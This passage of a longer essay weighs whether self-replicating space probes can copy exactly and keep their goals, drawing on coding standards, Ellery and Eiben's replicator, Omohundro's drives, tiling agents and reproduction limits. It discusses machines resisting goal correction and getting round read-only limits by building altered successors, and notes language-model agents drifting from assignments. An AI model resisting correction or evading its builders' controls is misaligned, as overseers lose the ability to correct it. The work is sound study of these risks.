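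Space agencies have long used such codes to protect data from spacecraft. They agree on common formats through the Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS), whose *TM Synchronization and Channel Coding* (2020) explains the reasons for its choices. In one recommended code, written (255,223), each block contains 223 information symbols and 32 check symbols, all eight bits long. Any two valid blocks differ in at least 33 symbols, so a block with up to 16 wrong symbols is still closer to the original than to any other valid block, and the decoder can restore it.

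In the worked example, the probability that at least one of a symbol's eight bits is wrong, making the symbol wrong, is about 8 × 10^-6. A block fails only if at least 17 of its 255 symbols are wrong. By the CCSDS formula, about one block in 3 × 10^60 fails.

| Method | Extra storage | Damage left in a copy of 10^12 bits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1,000,000 wrong bits |
| One parity bit per seven bits, with rereading | 14% | About 4 bad blocks |
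| Hamming (7,4) | 75% | About 5 bad blocks |
| Voting among three copies | 200% | 3 wrong bits |
| Reed-Solomon (255,223) | 14% | 2 × 10^-52 bad blocks |

Nobody could confirm the last figure by experiment. The simulated error curves that CCSDS publishes for this code go no lower than about one wrong bit in 100 million, and estimates below that rate assume that errors occur independently.

When a Reed-Solomon block has too many errors to repair, the decoder almost always detects this and can report it. CCSDS puts the chance of an undetected wrong repair below 1/16!, or about one in 21 trillion. This is valuable for a probe, which can stop and reread the bad block.

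Wiley would compute a checksum, a number derived from the whole description, as a final test of the finished copy. A random change has about a 10^-77 chance of leaving a 256-bit checksum unaltered. A checksum can't repair errors, but it can detect those the other codes miss. ECSS (2021), the European body for space engineering standards, describes a similar check on commands sent to spacecraft as a way to reduce undetected errors.

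### Ellery and Eiben's lunar replicator

In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, Ellery and Eiben apply these methods to a machine that would copy itself on the Moon from local materials. They want to prevent it from evolving because evolution would make it harder to control. They propose storing perhaps five copies of its description, just as the Space Shuttle carried five computers, and protecting them with several layers of codes. They also point to *Deinococcus radiodurans*, a bacterium whose four to ten genome copies help it survive extreme radiation.

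The layers follow spacecraft practice. An outer Reed-Solomon code protects the data, and an inner convolutional code, which mixes each bit with the six before it, protects the result. The inner decoder removes most scattered errors, but its failures produce bursts of errors, and ECSS (2020) warns that it may not flag them. Reed-Solomon codes handle bursts well because a symbol counts as one error whether one or eight of its bits are wrong. Interleaving spreads neighbouring symbols across different blocks. If a burst of 80 wrong symbols is spread across five blocks, each receives 16 and can still recover.

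The decoder must also be simple enough for the machine to build. Ellery and Eiben plan to print vacuum tubes, because the Moon has no chip factory, and to hold data in magnetic core memory, which stores each bit in a tiny ferrite ring. They describe a decoder for the convolutional code that would need only 514 artificial neurons, each a small analogue circuit. Core memory would be heavy. If each ring weighed a milligram (an invented figure), 10^12 of them would weigh 1,000 tonnes. Four extra copies would add 4,000 tonnes, while a Reed-Solomon code would add only about 140 tonnes. A replicator with this memory would need a far shorter description than the one in the worked example.

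Ellery and Eiben describe an error rate of one bit in 10^6 as typical for spacecraft communications, one in 10^9 as routinely achievable and one in 10^15 as desirable for up to a million machines. They note that the rate a replicator needs depends on the length of its description. If the description is 10^12 bits long, even the desirable rate would put a new error into about one copy in 1,000. Making a million copies would then introduce about 1,000 errors, and making 100 billion copies in an expansion across the galaxy would introduce about 100 million. If the description is a billion bits long, making a million copies would introduce about one error. A rate of one in 10^15 is therefore reasonable for a compact machine on the Moon but far too loose for probes that copy a large description across the galaxy.

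Most of their figures for the codes agree with the standard, including the 16 symbols that the (255,223) code can correct. They make three mistakes, none of which weakens the proposal. Their table gives the wrong number of information bits for the Hamming code, because their formula yields three for a seven-bit block, which is the number of check bits. They also say that the (7,4) code corrects one error and detects two. It can do either, but it needs an eighth bit to do both at once. Finally, they put the convolutional code first and the Reed-Solomon code last, which is the order for decoding, whereas a spacecraft encodes in the opposite order.

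Coding protects the description but doesn't prevent changes through learning, so Ellery and Eiben would also fix the connection strengths in the machine's neural circuits. Engineers would train the circuits beforehand, and the replicator would print them with those strengths built in. A pair of such neurons has already steered a small desktop robot around obstacles. The replicators would be able to receive messages but not send them, so they could not pool their computing power or teach one another what they had found out.

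Ellery and Eiben acknowledge that fixed connection strengths cause a practical problem, because no two printed circuits are quite alike and an analogue circuit needs adjustment to make up for the differences. But a machine that can adjust its own connections has the equipment for learning. A possible compromise is to tune each new circuit until it passes a fixed set of tests and then destroy the tuning component. The machine's behaviour would then depend on the tests, so they would need the same protection as the description.

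Their other safeguards control the supply of essential materials from the Earth and the Moon. In *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, Ellery (2022) accepts that error-correcting codes are the only measure in the earlier paper that would work for an interstellar probe.

### Shared faults and broken checkers

The tiny numbers above hold only if errors are independent. Suppose that once in a billion copyings, a power surge, a bug in the vote-counting program or some other fault damages every stored copy in the same way. Over 100 billion probes, this happens 100 times. With seven stored copies, independent errors add only about four wrong bits. Two more copies would almost eliminate those four but would not prevent any of the 100 shared failures.

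Engineers can guard against shared faults by making the copies differ. Four of the Space Shuttle's five computers ran the same software, and the fifth ran a program written by another company, so that one mistake could not disable them all. A probe could likewise store its description in several kinds of memory, in separate places, and check it with programs written by different teams. It is hard to estimate how much this would help, because engineers can't calculate the chance of a fault that none of them has thought of.

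A damaged decoder is especially dangerous because the probe builds its decoders from the description they protect. According to Ellery, mutations that disable one of the DNA repair systems in human cells raise the mutation rate by two or three orders of magnitude, and cancers often begin this way. A probe that lost all its error correction would make a million errors per copy, and its line would probably die out within a generation or two. Partial damage could do more harm, because the line could survive and evolve if most of the errors were harmless. For example, if two of five stored copies became unreadable, the probe would vote among the remaining three, and its errors would rise from one per 100,000 copies to three per copy. A probe should therefore stop reproducing once it loses part of its protection, even if its description is still correct.

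It also matters whether a probe copies its encoded blocks directly or decodes and re-encodes them first. If a probe with a broken decoder copies its Reed-Solomon blocks as they stand, the new description has about 1.1 million wrong bits spread over 560 million blocks. Hardly any block has more than one, so a working decoder in the offspring can repair them all. But if the broken decoder changes the content of a block and then calculates new check symbols to match, the block becomes valid, and every later decoder will preserve the error as original data. Comparing the result with a checksum from the first launch would catch this, provided the decoder had been unable to alter the checksum.

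### Correct instructions and faulty machines

A probe that copies its instructions perfectly can still build a faulty machine. Ellery answers Kowald in a single sentence, saying that measurement and calibration would stop errors in tools from building up. He cites only a book on the history of precision engineering, so this claim has much less support than his claims about coding. Error-correcting codes work because a bit is either right or wrong and a machine can restore it exactly, whereas the diameter of a shaft can be wrong by any amount, and a probe can only measure shafts and reject the bad ones.

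In *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026), Marinko questions whether a probe could make the parts at all. Factories on Earth concentrate ore using water, air and gravity, which are scarce or absent on an asteroid. Smelting needs furnaces with heat-resistant linings, and making those linings requires a furnace. Freitas's 1980 study for NASA assumed that a factory could make 90 to 96 percent of its own components and import the rest. If those percentages refer to mass, a 100-tonne factory would still need 4 to 10 tonnes of imports. Marinko points out that these imports are the hardest parts to make, including computer chips, precision bearings, sensors and the plastic insulation on wires. He adds that engineers have no experience of machines much older than the 50-year-old Voyager spacecraft, whereas a probe might have to survive for tens of thousands of years before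 it built anything.

Readers replied that some asteroids are mostly nickel and iron, that others contain several percent of carbon compounds from which a probe might make insulation, and that a spinning factory would have artificial gravity. Several agreed with Marinko about chips. The replies show that the raw materials exist, but they don't include the worked-out process Marinko had asked for to turn them into finished parts.

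If he is right that probes cannot reproduce, they cannot burn the cosmic commons. His doubts matter more for exact copying if probes can reproduce, but only with difficulty. A probe that found no suitable carbon might need glass insulation instead of plastic, and different machines to apply it. Either the builders foresee every such substitution and include it in the description, or the probe has to work it out for itself. If the probe works it out, it is redesigning its offspring, and error correction cannot control those changes.

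### Sabotage

Error-correcting codes guard against accidents, but a saboteur can get around them. Anyone who can write to a probe's memory can change the description, calculate new check symbols and a new checksum, and leave a file that passes every test. Retroviruses are a rough biological parallel. They insert their genes into a cell's DNA, and the cell then copies and repairs those genes along with its own. Ellery notes that about 8 percent of the human genome consists of the remains of such viruses.

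Digital signatures would make it harder for a saboteur to alter the description from which probes are built. The builders would sign the description with a secret key kept at home, and each probe would use a matching public key to check the signature before it built an offspring. A saboteur could read the description but could not sign an altered one. The scheme fails if someone steals the secret key, if mathematicians learn to forge signatures at any time during the expansion, or if the saboteur reaches the machine and replaces the part that does the checking. The probes could not sign changes either, so a probe that found a real improvement would have to ask home to sign it, and from the far side of the galaxy the answer would take up to 200,000 years.

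### Are unchangeable replicators easy to build?

In online discussions about advanced AI, some participants regard evolution among copies as a solved engineering problem. They argue that a few extra bits would prevent every error until the end of the universe. In their view, a superintelligent machine would add those bits because losing, say, 0.001 percent of its resources to complete protection is better than risking all of them to mutant descendants. It would also have no use for random mutation, because it could design improvements itself.

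The participants' main point is sound, as the Reed-Solomon figures show, but some of them overstate it. If a Reed-Solomon coded file is twice as long as the message, up to half of it can be corrupt without loss, provided the machine knows which symbols are bad. CCSDS explains that the code can repair twice as many errors at known positions as at unknown ones, so the limit is a quarter if the machine doesn't know where the damage is. One participant suggests that more than half of a coded file that length can be corrupt without loss, which exceeds both limits. The chance of an error is also never zero, although another participant calls it "absolutely zero". It can be negligible for independent errors, but nobody can calculate it for shared faults.

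The critics' best objection is that even if codes preserve the goal file exactly, a machine whose reasoning improves may come to interpret the same goal differently, and no checksum would detect the change. Those who think goals are easy to preserve reply that a machine would redesign itself only a few times, before it began to spread, and would take great care over its goals because it would lose so much by damaging them. This is plausible if the builders know at launch everything their probes will need, but much less plausible if the probes must work out how to make insulation from whatever they find.

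Another participant argues that perfect copying is itself a danger. If a machine with harmful goals spread across the universe this way, its copies would never split into competing kinds, and natural selection could never undo the mistake. Hintze's populations that stopped mutating had likewise lost the ability to evolve. Exact copying therefore makes a mistake in the original goals more serious, and no error-detecting code can catch such a mistake.

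Ellery and Eiben discuss a different approach, in which errors would still occur but would always be fatal. A designer could try to write the description so that any change stopped the machine from reproducing. LaBar and colleagues found a few digital organisms that barely evolved, which suggests that such brittleness can occur. Nobody could test every change to a description of 10^12 bits, but a machine that could start only if its checksum matched would have nearly the same effect. Ellery and Eiben also consider letting a replicator learn or evolve within set bounds. They are sceptical because they think partial control gives an illusion of control, which makes it more dangerous than none. That is too strong as a general rule, since a limit that fails one time in a thousand still works the other 999 times. But it is a fair warning to builders who would launch more machines because they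 trusted the limit.

A less drastic way to keep some adaptability is to let each probe learn during its life but not pass on what it learned to its offspring. Animal genes work this way, since they do not record what a parent has learned. Every new probe would start with the original goals and relearn the rest. If relearning added one year to a 100-year hop, a rival line whose offspring inherited their parents' experience would gain about one hop in every 100, or roughly 100 hops over a journey of 10,000 hops. Hanson's race would therefore favour builders who allowed inherited learning, despite the risk to their goals.

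## Formal work on keeping goals through learning and redesign

Suppose two probes leave the same factory with identical descriptions, and neither ever suffers a copying error. One works among metal-rich asteroids for a century and the other among icy moons. Both learn from what they find and design offspring to suit their surroundings. Error-correcting codes will preserve whatever each probe writes down, but they can't keep the two lines pursuing the same goals. That would take goal stability, which means keeping the same goals through copying, learning and redesign. Researchers disagree about whether a capable machine would try to keep its goals and whether it could.

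### Why an agent would guard its goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the best-known argument that an agent would keep its goal. An agent chooses the action that it predicts will best serve its goal, and one possible action is to change that goal. A later self with a different goal would act for that goal instead, which is nearly always worse by the standard of the present one. The agent therefore refuses the change, and for the same reason it won't build a successor with other goals. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist gave it the goal of burning them, it would spend its future destroying what it now values. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, calls such a tendency a drive, meaning that it will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it.

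The argument depends on how the agent scores the future. Let s_t be the state of the world at time t. Let V_0 be the score that the agent's present goal gives to a state, and V_t the score given by whatever goal it has at time t. Omohundro's agent picks the action with the highest expected value of

Σ_t V_0(s_t).

An agent could instead add up V_t(s_t), judging each moment by the goal it will have then, or it could consider only the current year. For example, a probe might expect to complete 100 surveys if it keeps its goal of surveying moons, or to complete 5 surveys and make 1,000 copies if it adopts the goal of making copies. Either way, it will finish one survey this year.

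| How the probe scores the future | Keep the surveying goal | Adopt the copying goal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the goal it has now | 100 | 5 | Keep |
| By the goal it will have at each moment | 100 | 1,000 | Change |
| By its present goal, this year only | 1 | 1 | Either |

Tom Everitt and colleagues studied self-modifying agents in 2016 and concluded that an agent resists a change of goal if it evaluates the future by its current goal.

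Omohundro's claim is broader, because he expects almost any capable machine to protect its goals. This is a case of instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate goals help with nearly every final goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) explains that, if this idea is right, an observer could predict some of a machine's behaviour without knowing its final goals. Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, tests the idea with decision theory and finds that even agents with randomly chosen desires lean towards preserving them, though this is not guaranteed.

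Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. In a critic's simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. She doesn't press it, and she doesn't paint on the second day. In their view, she never failed to take the means to a goal she had, because she did what painting required on the first day and no longer had the goal on the second.

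In an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, the critic replies that Marian was irrational to decide not to press the button, because she wanted a blue wall at that moment and had to keep the goal to get one. The critic seems right about any agent whose goal concerns how the wall ends up. Southan accepts in the discussion that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, and that machines might keep their goals for reasons other than instrumental rationality. Either view has much the same practical result for someone building a probe, who has to make sure that it judges the future by its present goal and can't count on intelligence alone to ensure this.

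### Where the argument fails

An agent can protect a goal only if it has a definite one. Omohundro concedes that early systems may have goals buried in complicated programs, but he expects them to work out those goals and write them down so that later versions cannot misread them. Writing the goals down could change them. A probe with a thousand habits, each sensible in the setting where it was learned, would have to decide what single aim they add up to, and an identical probe with different experience might decide differently. Language-model agents, whose goals nobody has written out in this form, have drifted from their assignments within a few dozen steps.

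*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that even a machine that maximizes its goals may have many of them, so the argument that machines would resist being switched off also needs a rule for balancing goals that conflict. The same gap affects goal preservation. Suppose a probe's goals are to survey moons, to reproduce and to spare living worlds. Until something fixes the relative weights of these goals, the probe can't tell whether a redesign that helps with two of them and weakens the third is a loss.

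Omohundro also describes exceptions of his own. An agent short of memory might delete part of its goal if it expected never to use that part. He thinks this unlikely, and the saving would be tiny for a probe, but the Eudaimonians' instruction to stop racing would be an obvious candidate for deletion because it goes unused for billions of years. An agent might also gain from changing its goals in public, a case he credits to Carl Shulman. If its rivals see it add a desire to punish attackers, however much this harms the agent itself, they have a reason to leave it alone.

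Pressure from rivals can have a similar effect. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, suggests that a very poor system might accept payment to change its goals, and that a defeated one would prefer a partial change to destruction. Suppose a restrained line of probes expects to hold only 1 percent of the stars in its region, all devoted to its original purpose. With a greedier goal, it would hold half of the stars and devote a fifth of those to the original purpose. That is 10 percent of the region's stars, so the change is ten times better by the standard of the original goal.

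A line of probes could often get the benefit of greedier goals by acting greedily for a while and keeping the goals it has. Actually changing its goals helps only when others can inspect them and would refuse to deal with it unless they had changed. But the change would last after the pressure had passed, because the line's new goals would give it no reason to change back.

A machine whose goals favour redesigning itself would also be hard to stop. Omohundro expects an intelligent machine to treat any barrier as a problem to solve. A machine that couldn't alter its own program could build another machine to run an altered version. Ellery's proposal to keep a probe's control system in read-only memory would therefore work better against accidental changes than against a probe with a reason to redesign its offspring.

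### The problem of trusting a successor

An agent that wants to keep its goals still has to know whether its successor shares them. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant call this problem robust delegation in *Embedded Agency* (2019). The first agent chooses the successor's exact design but can't foresee everything the successor will do, because the successor will be much more intelligent. Learning raises the same problem, because an agent's future self is another part of the world that the agent has to predict.

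In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Marcello Herreshoff gave the problem a mathematical form. Yudkowsky announced their paper in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. A tiling agent approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, including in their goals, so the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

Yudkowsky wanted the agent to rely on proofs because tests leave some chance of failure at every redesign. If each redesign had a one-in-10,000 chance of corrupting the goal, a line that made 10,000 redesigns would have a 63 percent chance of at least one corruption. To keep the total risk at 1 percent, the chance per redesign would have to be about one in a million. A proof adds no risk at each step if its assumptions are true. Yudkowsky accepted that the setting is far from any realistic machine. He compared it to working out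 how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power, which shows that someone understands the problem even though it doesn't produce a chess computer.

Suppose that a parent probe acts only when its proof system, T, proves the action safe, and that it is thinking of building a child that follows the same rule. It can't check the child's future actions one by one, because the child will visit places the parent has never seen. It has to argue in general terms:

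1. The child will take an action only if T proves that action safe.
2. Whatever T proves safe is safe.
3. Therefore everything the child does will be safe.

The parent can confirm the first line by reading the child's program. The second line seems safe to assume, since the parent already relies on T to choose its own actions, but the parent can't prove it.

The obstacle is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. For any proof system T strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, if T proves the statement "if T proves X, then X is true", then T also proves X. This means that unless T can already prove a claim, it cannot prove that a future T-proof of that claim would be correct. The derivation uses a sentence, L, that amounts to "if T proves L, then X is true".

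1. Suppose that T proves L. T can also prove that it has proved L, and by combining the two it proves X.
2. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves X".
3. If T also proves "if T proves X, then X is true", it can join the two statements to get "if T proves L, then X is true". That is L, so T has proved L.
4. By step 1, T now proves X.

A parent that trusts all of T's proofs must accept that if T proves "dismantling the home planet is safe", then dismantling it is safe. Accepting this is enough for T to prove the claim. The same holds for any other claim, including "1 = 2". A system that assumes that all its proofs are correct can therefore prove anything, so its safety proofs are worthless.

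### Ever weaker proof systems

The parent can still trust a system weaker than its own. Let T_0 be ordinary arithmetic, let T_1 be T_0 plus the assumption that everything T_0 proves is true, and let T_2 add the same assumption about T_1. A parent that reasons with T_2 can approve a child that uses T_1, and the child can approve a grandchild that uses T_0. But the grandchild can't approve a child that also uses T_0. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

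Builders who knew that the expansion would take 10,000 hops could start with T_10,000, and the line would reach the far side of the galaxy before it ran out of weaker systems to use. The loss of strength would still matter, because later probes would be unable to prove the safety of some plans that an early probe could prove safe. No probe could approve offspring that reasoned with a stronger system than its own, even though the line is meant to improve.

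Yudkowsky and Herreshoff avoided the decline by constructing two infinite sequences of agents, according to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), by the mathematician Nik Weaver. Each agent can justify switching on the next, and no agent's reasoning falls below a set minimum strength. One construction uses an unspecified whole number, κ. Every agent has the same axioms, but it trusts its child's proofs only with κ replaced by κ − 1. If κ is zero, the agent makes no claim about its child, so it has no such claim to get wrong. If the axioms are sound for one value of κ, they are sound for the next, and therefore for every value. An outsider can follow this argument, but the agents can't prove its conclusion. They can rely on their descendants for some number of generations, but they can't prove that the number is unlimited.

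Weaver proposes a more cautious arrangement, in which the second agent may think but not act. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its program it may change. For instance, a probe might install a better planner but keep its original decision-maker in charge. This would preserve the original goals as long as the original decision-maker could follow the new planner's reasoning, which becomes less likely as the planner improves.

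Another response is to change the logic. The derivation of Löb's theorem depends on assumptions about what a system can prove about its own proofs, and most standard models of knowledge and belief make matching assumptions about what an agent knows about its own knowledge. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several of these models become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences about its own beliefs. It offers two replacements that would let an agent reason about itself without contradiction, but a probe would still have to show that its offspring had the right goals.

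### Trust without proof

People trust their future judgement without proving it sound, and a machine could do the same by assigning probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the plan to reach every galaxy, with noticing that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason this way. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would build successors like themselves, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had left that question open in 2013.

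In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues filled part of this gap with logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements nobody has yet proved or refuted, and improves them over time. It treats the probabilities as prices in a betting market and adjusts them so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. A reasoner that uses this method comes to trust its future judgments. Roughly, if it learned that it would later give a claim a probability of at least 90 percent, it would do so now. Löb's theorem forbids a similar self-trust in the case of proofs.

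Trusting a successor's beliefs, however, is only part of trusting what it will do. The guarantees of logical induction also hold only in the long run, with no useful bound on how long that is. LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this work appears, lists an article called "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard" on its *Tiling Agents* page.

Demski and colleagues sketch some positive results for agents that maximize expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the possible outcomes. They study several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it saw its evidence. Such an agent has less reason to disagree with its later self, since both act on a policy chosen from the same starting point. The results give conditions under which the agents would tile, but nobody has built a probe or any other machine that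 meets those conditions over many generations.

Probabilities also bring back the risk that made Yudkowsky prefer proofs, because a small doubt about each child adds up over thousands of generations.

The Löbian obstacle matters less if a machine can rewrite only part of itself. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski's call for help with this research, would prefer to assume that the top level of the learning system stays fixed while everything below it becomes more capable. A probe built this way would never have to approve a completely new mind. This seems the better choice for builders, although the fixed top level would have to evaluate situations nobody had imagined at launch.

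### Keeping the original mind on file

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) examines goal stability without requiring a proof. It considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that can do roughly any mental work a person can. According to its summary, institutions built on AGI could, with high probability, pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. Crossing the galaxy in short hops would take about one million years.

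Human institutions lose their original values partly because their leaders age and die. A digital mind needn't age or die, since its keepers can store it exactly, protect the file with error-correcting codes and restart the original if the working version begins to drift. They can also ask the original what its values imply when a new kind of case comes up.

Finnveden and colleagues accept that an AGI's values might be spread across many habits and intuitions, as human values seem to be, so that new experience could shift them. Restarting the AGI from a saved file addresses this problem well, because the restored mind has none of the later experience. They also require that nothing outside the institution disrupt it, a condition that is hard to meet when settlers are racing against one another. They claim that such stability is feasible and treat whether it is desirable as a separate question.

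Suppose a probe's instructions forbid it from mining any world with life. After 80 years in a new system, it finds that the best source of carbon is a moon with lakes of liquid methane. Crystals on the lake beds grow, break apart and pass on their patterns of flaws to the fragments. Some patterns spread faster than others. The crystals contain no cells, water or DNA, and nobody thought of anything like them when writing the rule.

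The probe has a sealed copy of the mind its builders approved. It checks the file, starts the copy, shows it the measurements and asks whether mining the moon would break the rule. It then obeys the answer and shuts the copy down without saving what the copy has learned, so the next difficult case will begin from the same file. The probe's working mind may have changed a great deal in 80 years, but this does no harm as long as it still consults the copy and obeys its answer.

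However, a probe that has drifted might not ask. If it had come to care mainly about carbon, it could classify the crystals as ordinary ore. Builders could reduce this risk by having the copy wake on a fixed schedule and inspect the probe's plans. The copy would still depend on the working mind for its briefing, since 80 years of measurements are too much to read from the beginning. A slanted summary might lead it to the wrong answer even if every statement in the summary were true.

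A vote among several copies of the mind could fail, because identical minds with identical briefings would probably all make the same mistake. The copies would need to start from different parts of the evidence.

The probe must also decide whether to pass the ruling on to its offspring. If it does, they save time but inherit a growing body of past rulings, which can drift just as the records of language-model agents did. If it doesn't, a sister probe with slightly different measurements may get the opposite answer about similar crystals. That difference would come from the evidence, not from an inherited change of goals.

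### Goals in outdated concepts

The sealed copy may have no right answer to whether the crystals are alive. On Earth, nearly everything that people call alive is made of cells, keeps its own chemistry in balance, and reproduces with inherited variation. Because these features occur together, the builders never had to choose which of them define life. The crystals have only inherited variation. If that is enough, the rule protects them, but it also protects any line of probes whose descriptions mutate, including a greedy one. If living things must have cells, the rule allows the probe to mine the moon. More knowledge of chemistry wouldn't settle the question, because the builders hadn't intended either meaning.

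A better understanding of the world can also show that a concept refers to nothing. Many biologists once believed that living things contained a vital force. If builders had then told a probe to spare anything with a vital force, a literal reading of the rule would protect nothing, because no such force exists. A more generous reading would protect whatever the builders thought had the force, including trees and whales, but would not settle whether to spare the crystals.

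Peter de Blanc named this problem an ontological crisis in 2011. An agent's ontology is its model of what exists, and a goal defined in one model may have no definite meaning in the next. He discussed translating goals by matching parts of the old model with parts of the new one that behave similarly. This works for a concept that has a close successor in the new model, but the crystals had no counterpart in the builders' model.

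A commenter on Yudkowsky's post found the same gap in his own design for a safe machine, which had a fixed goal and beliefs that could change. The goal makes sense only given certain beliefs, so fixing the goal doesn't fix its meaning. Freezing the beliefs too would limit the probe to the science known at its launch. The restored copy faces a milder version of this choice. It has to learn new concepts to understand the question, but the more it learns, the less certain it is that it will answer as the builders would have.

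Proofs don't avoid the difficulty either. A parent probe might prove that its child will obey the formula for "no life harmed", but the child could obey it and still harm the crystals if the formula doesn't count them as life.

### The cost of fixing the wrong goal

Stable goals, like exact copying, preserve any mistake the builders made at the start. If the builders protected planets with life but forgot moons, a line of probes with perfectly stable goals would go on mining inhabited moons across the whole galaxy. A line whose goals drifted might eventually spare those moons by accident, or might do something worse.

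Builders could try to correct the mistake by radio. If they notice it D years after launch, and the frontier advances at a fraction v of the speed of light, their message catches up with the frontier

D/(1 − v)

years after launch. For a mistake that they notice after 1,000 years, the delay depends heavily on speed.

| Speed of the frontier (share of light speed) | Message arrives (years after launch) | Distance from home (light-years) |
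|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,111 | 111 |
| 50% | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 100,000 | 99,000 |

Slow probes would therefore leave time to reconsider. But a race favours fast probes, and the fastest would have travelled as far as the galaxy is wide before the correction arrived.

The probes would also have to accept the correction. By Omohundro's argument, a probe that judges the future by its present goal has reason to resist it, just as a chess-playing robot would resist learning to value checkers. Builders would want the probe to refuse changes from accidents and rivals but accept genuine ones from home. One participant in the discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* believes researchers have not yet found a satisfactory formal description of a machine that is indifferent to changes in its goals. The obvious attempt is to score each moment by the goal the machine has at that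 moment, but this gives the machine a reason to adopt the goal that is easiest to satisfy.

Builders who doubted their own judgement could store that doubt along with the goals. The sealed mind might then treat the ban on mining living planets as a first attempt and remain open to reasons for extending it to moons. Exact storage would preserve this willingness to reconsider, but also the builders' idea of what counts as a good reason. If that idea were wrong, the probe might abandon a correct rule.

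## Limits on reproduction and policing among copies

Exact copying and stable goals protect the cosmic commons only if nearly every probe keeps its original goals, and filling the galaxy would take about 100 billion probes. Builders could instead expect some copies to go wrong and restrict what a faulty one can do. They might limit reproduction, equip probes to restrain one another, or put all launches under one authority.

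### Counting generations

In 1961, the biologist Leonard Hayflick found that human cells in a laboratory dish divide about 50 times and then stop. The limit comes from telomeres, stretches of DNA at the ends of the chromosomes that shorten at each division. Ellery and Eiben suggest a similar limit for self-replicating machines. Each machine would pass on a number one lower than its own, and a machine that received zero would not reproduce. Majority voting among stored copies of the number would protect it from errors.

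A mutant can escape the generation limit by breaking or resetting its counter. Between 85 and 90 percent of human cancers escape a similar limit by switching on telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds telomeres. Suppose each probe builds two offspring, the cap is 20 generations, and each copying has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking the counter. The probes make about 2.1 million copies before they stop, so there is an 88 percent chance that at least one counter breaks. The fault brings no advantage until the 20th generation. After that, only the mutant's descendants still reproduce, and they can spread through the rest of the galaxy.

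Even an intact counter would not hold down the number of probes, because a cap that lets them cross the galaxy is far too high. A quota that parents divide among their offspring would work better. A probe with a quota of seven would count itself as one and give three to each of two offspring. Each of those would keep one and give one to each of its own two offspring, making seven probes in all. The total could never exceed the original quota, however many generations it took. But the quota is only a number in memory, so a probe could escape the limit by giving its whole quota to each of its offspring. A neighbour could detect this only by comparing the records of the entire family.

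### Factories and scarce supplies

Builders could instead ration something physical that reproduction requires. In the strictest version, a single factory would build all the machines. Eiben's EvoSphere, a plan for evolving robots, works this way. Robots can combine their designs freely, but one "birth clinic" builds every new body, and its operators can shut it down if they dislike the results. Existing robots would keep working, but no new ones would be built. To escape this limit, a robot would have to build its own clinic, a much larger step than breaking a counter.

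Ellery and Eiben consider complete centralization impractical because it gives up exponential growth, which is much of the appeal of self-replication. But growth matters less over the million years it would take to cross the galaxy, since one factory making 100,000 probes a year could supply 100 billion in that time. At 450 tonnes each, the payloads would weigh 45 million tonnes a year, less than 3 percent of the steel the world now produces, although the fuel would weigh far more. Centralization may not prevent replication, however, because a machine that can build anything useful from an asteroid already has much of the equipment it needs to build a probe, and learning or redesign might supply the rest.

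Ellery and Eiben would let machines on the Moon reproduce but would control two supplies, either of which could be cut off to halt growth. The first is salt, which is scarce on the Moon and would come from Earth. Without it, the machines could not make silicone plastics, transparent glass or some of the magnets for their motors, and they could not renew the chemicals they use to extract metals. The second is a group of metals, tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium, which would come from asteroid deposits at the lunar south pole. Without these, the machines could not make tool steel or the cathodes in their vacuum tubes.

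Without new salt, the machines would keep running for a while because their chemistry recycles some of it. If they recovered 98 percent in each cycle, half the stock would remain after 34 cycles. A variant that recovered 99 percent would last twice as long, and one that took its neighbours apart for their salt could last even longer. Among any machines that could still vary, a shortage would therefore favour those that wasted less salt or took it from others. Ellery and Eiben also concede that withholding salt would not work on Mars.

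A limited supply of parts could restrict an interstellar probe's reproduction only if the probe needed something it could not find in any planetary system. Computer chips might work, since they are among the hardest parts to make. If each probe needed one gram of chips from home, 100 billion probes would need 100,000 tonnes, and the first probes would have to carry the stock for all their descendants. This quota would be hard to copy, unlike a number in memory. Selection would still favour a variant that needed only half a gram, took chips from other probes or could make its own.

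### Instructions from outside

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes the broadcast architecture, a design in which the machine contains no description of itself. An outside source sends instructions one at a time, and the machine carries them out without computing or storing anything. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed in 1992 that broadcast instructions could replace stored ones in molecular manufacturing. The book also describes an early design by Ralph Merkle in which sound waves carry the instructions to tiny constructors that can do little more than move an arm on command. Reproduction stops if the signal stops, and a faulty constructor has no stored description to pass on.

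A constructor might still inherit something that was never in the broadcast. If it measured each new arm against its own, its offspring would inherit any error in the arm's length, like the tool errors in Kowald's model. Freitas and Merkle discuss this kind of heritable information, which bypasses the instructions. They also quote Yudkowsky, who asks whether designers have checked that no likely mutation leads to another working design.

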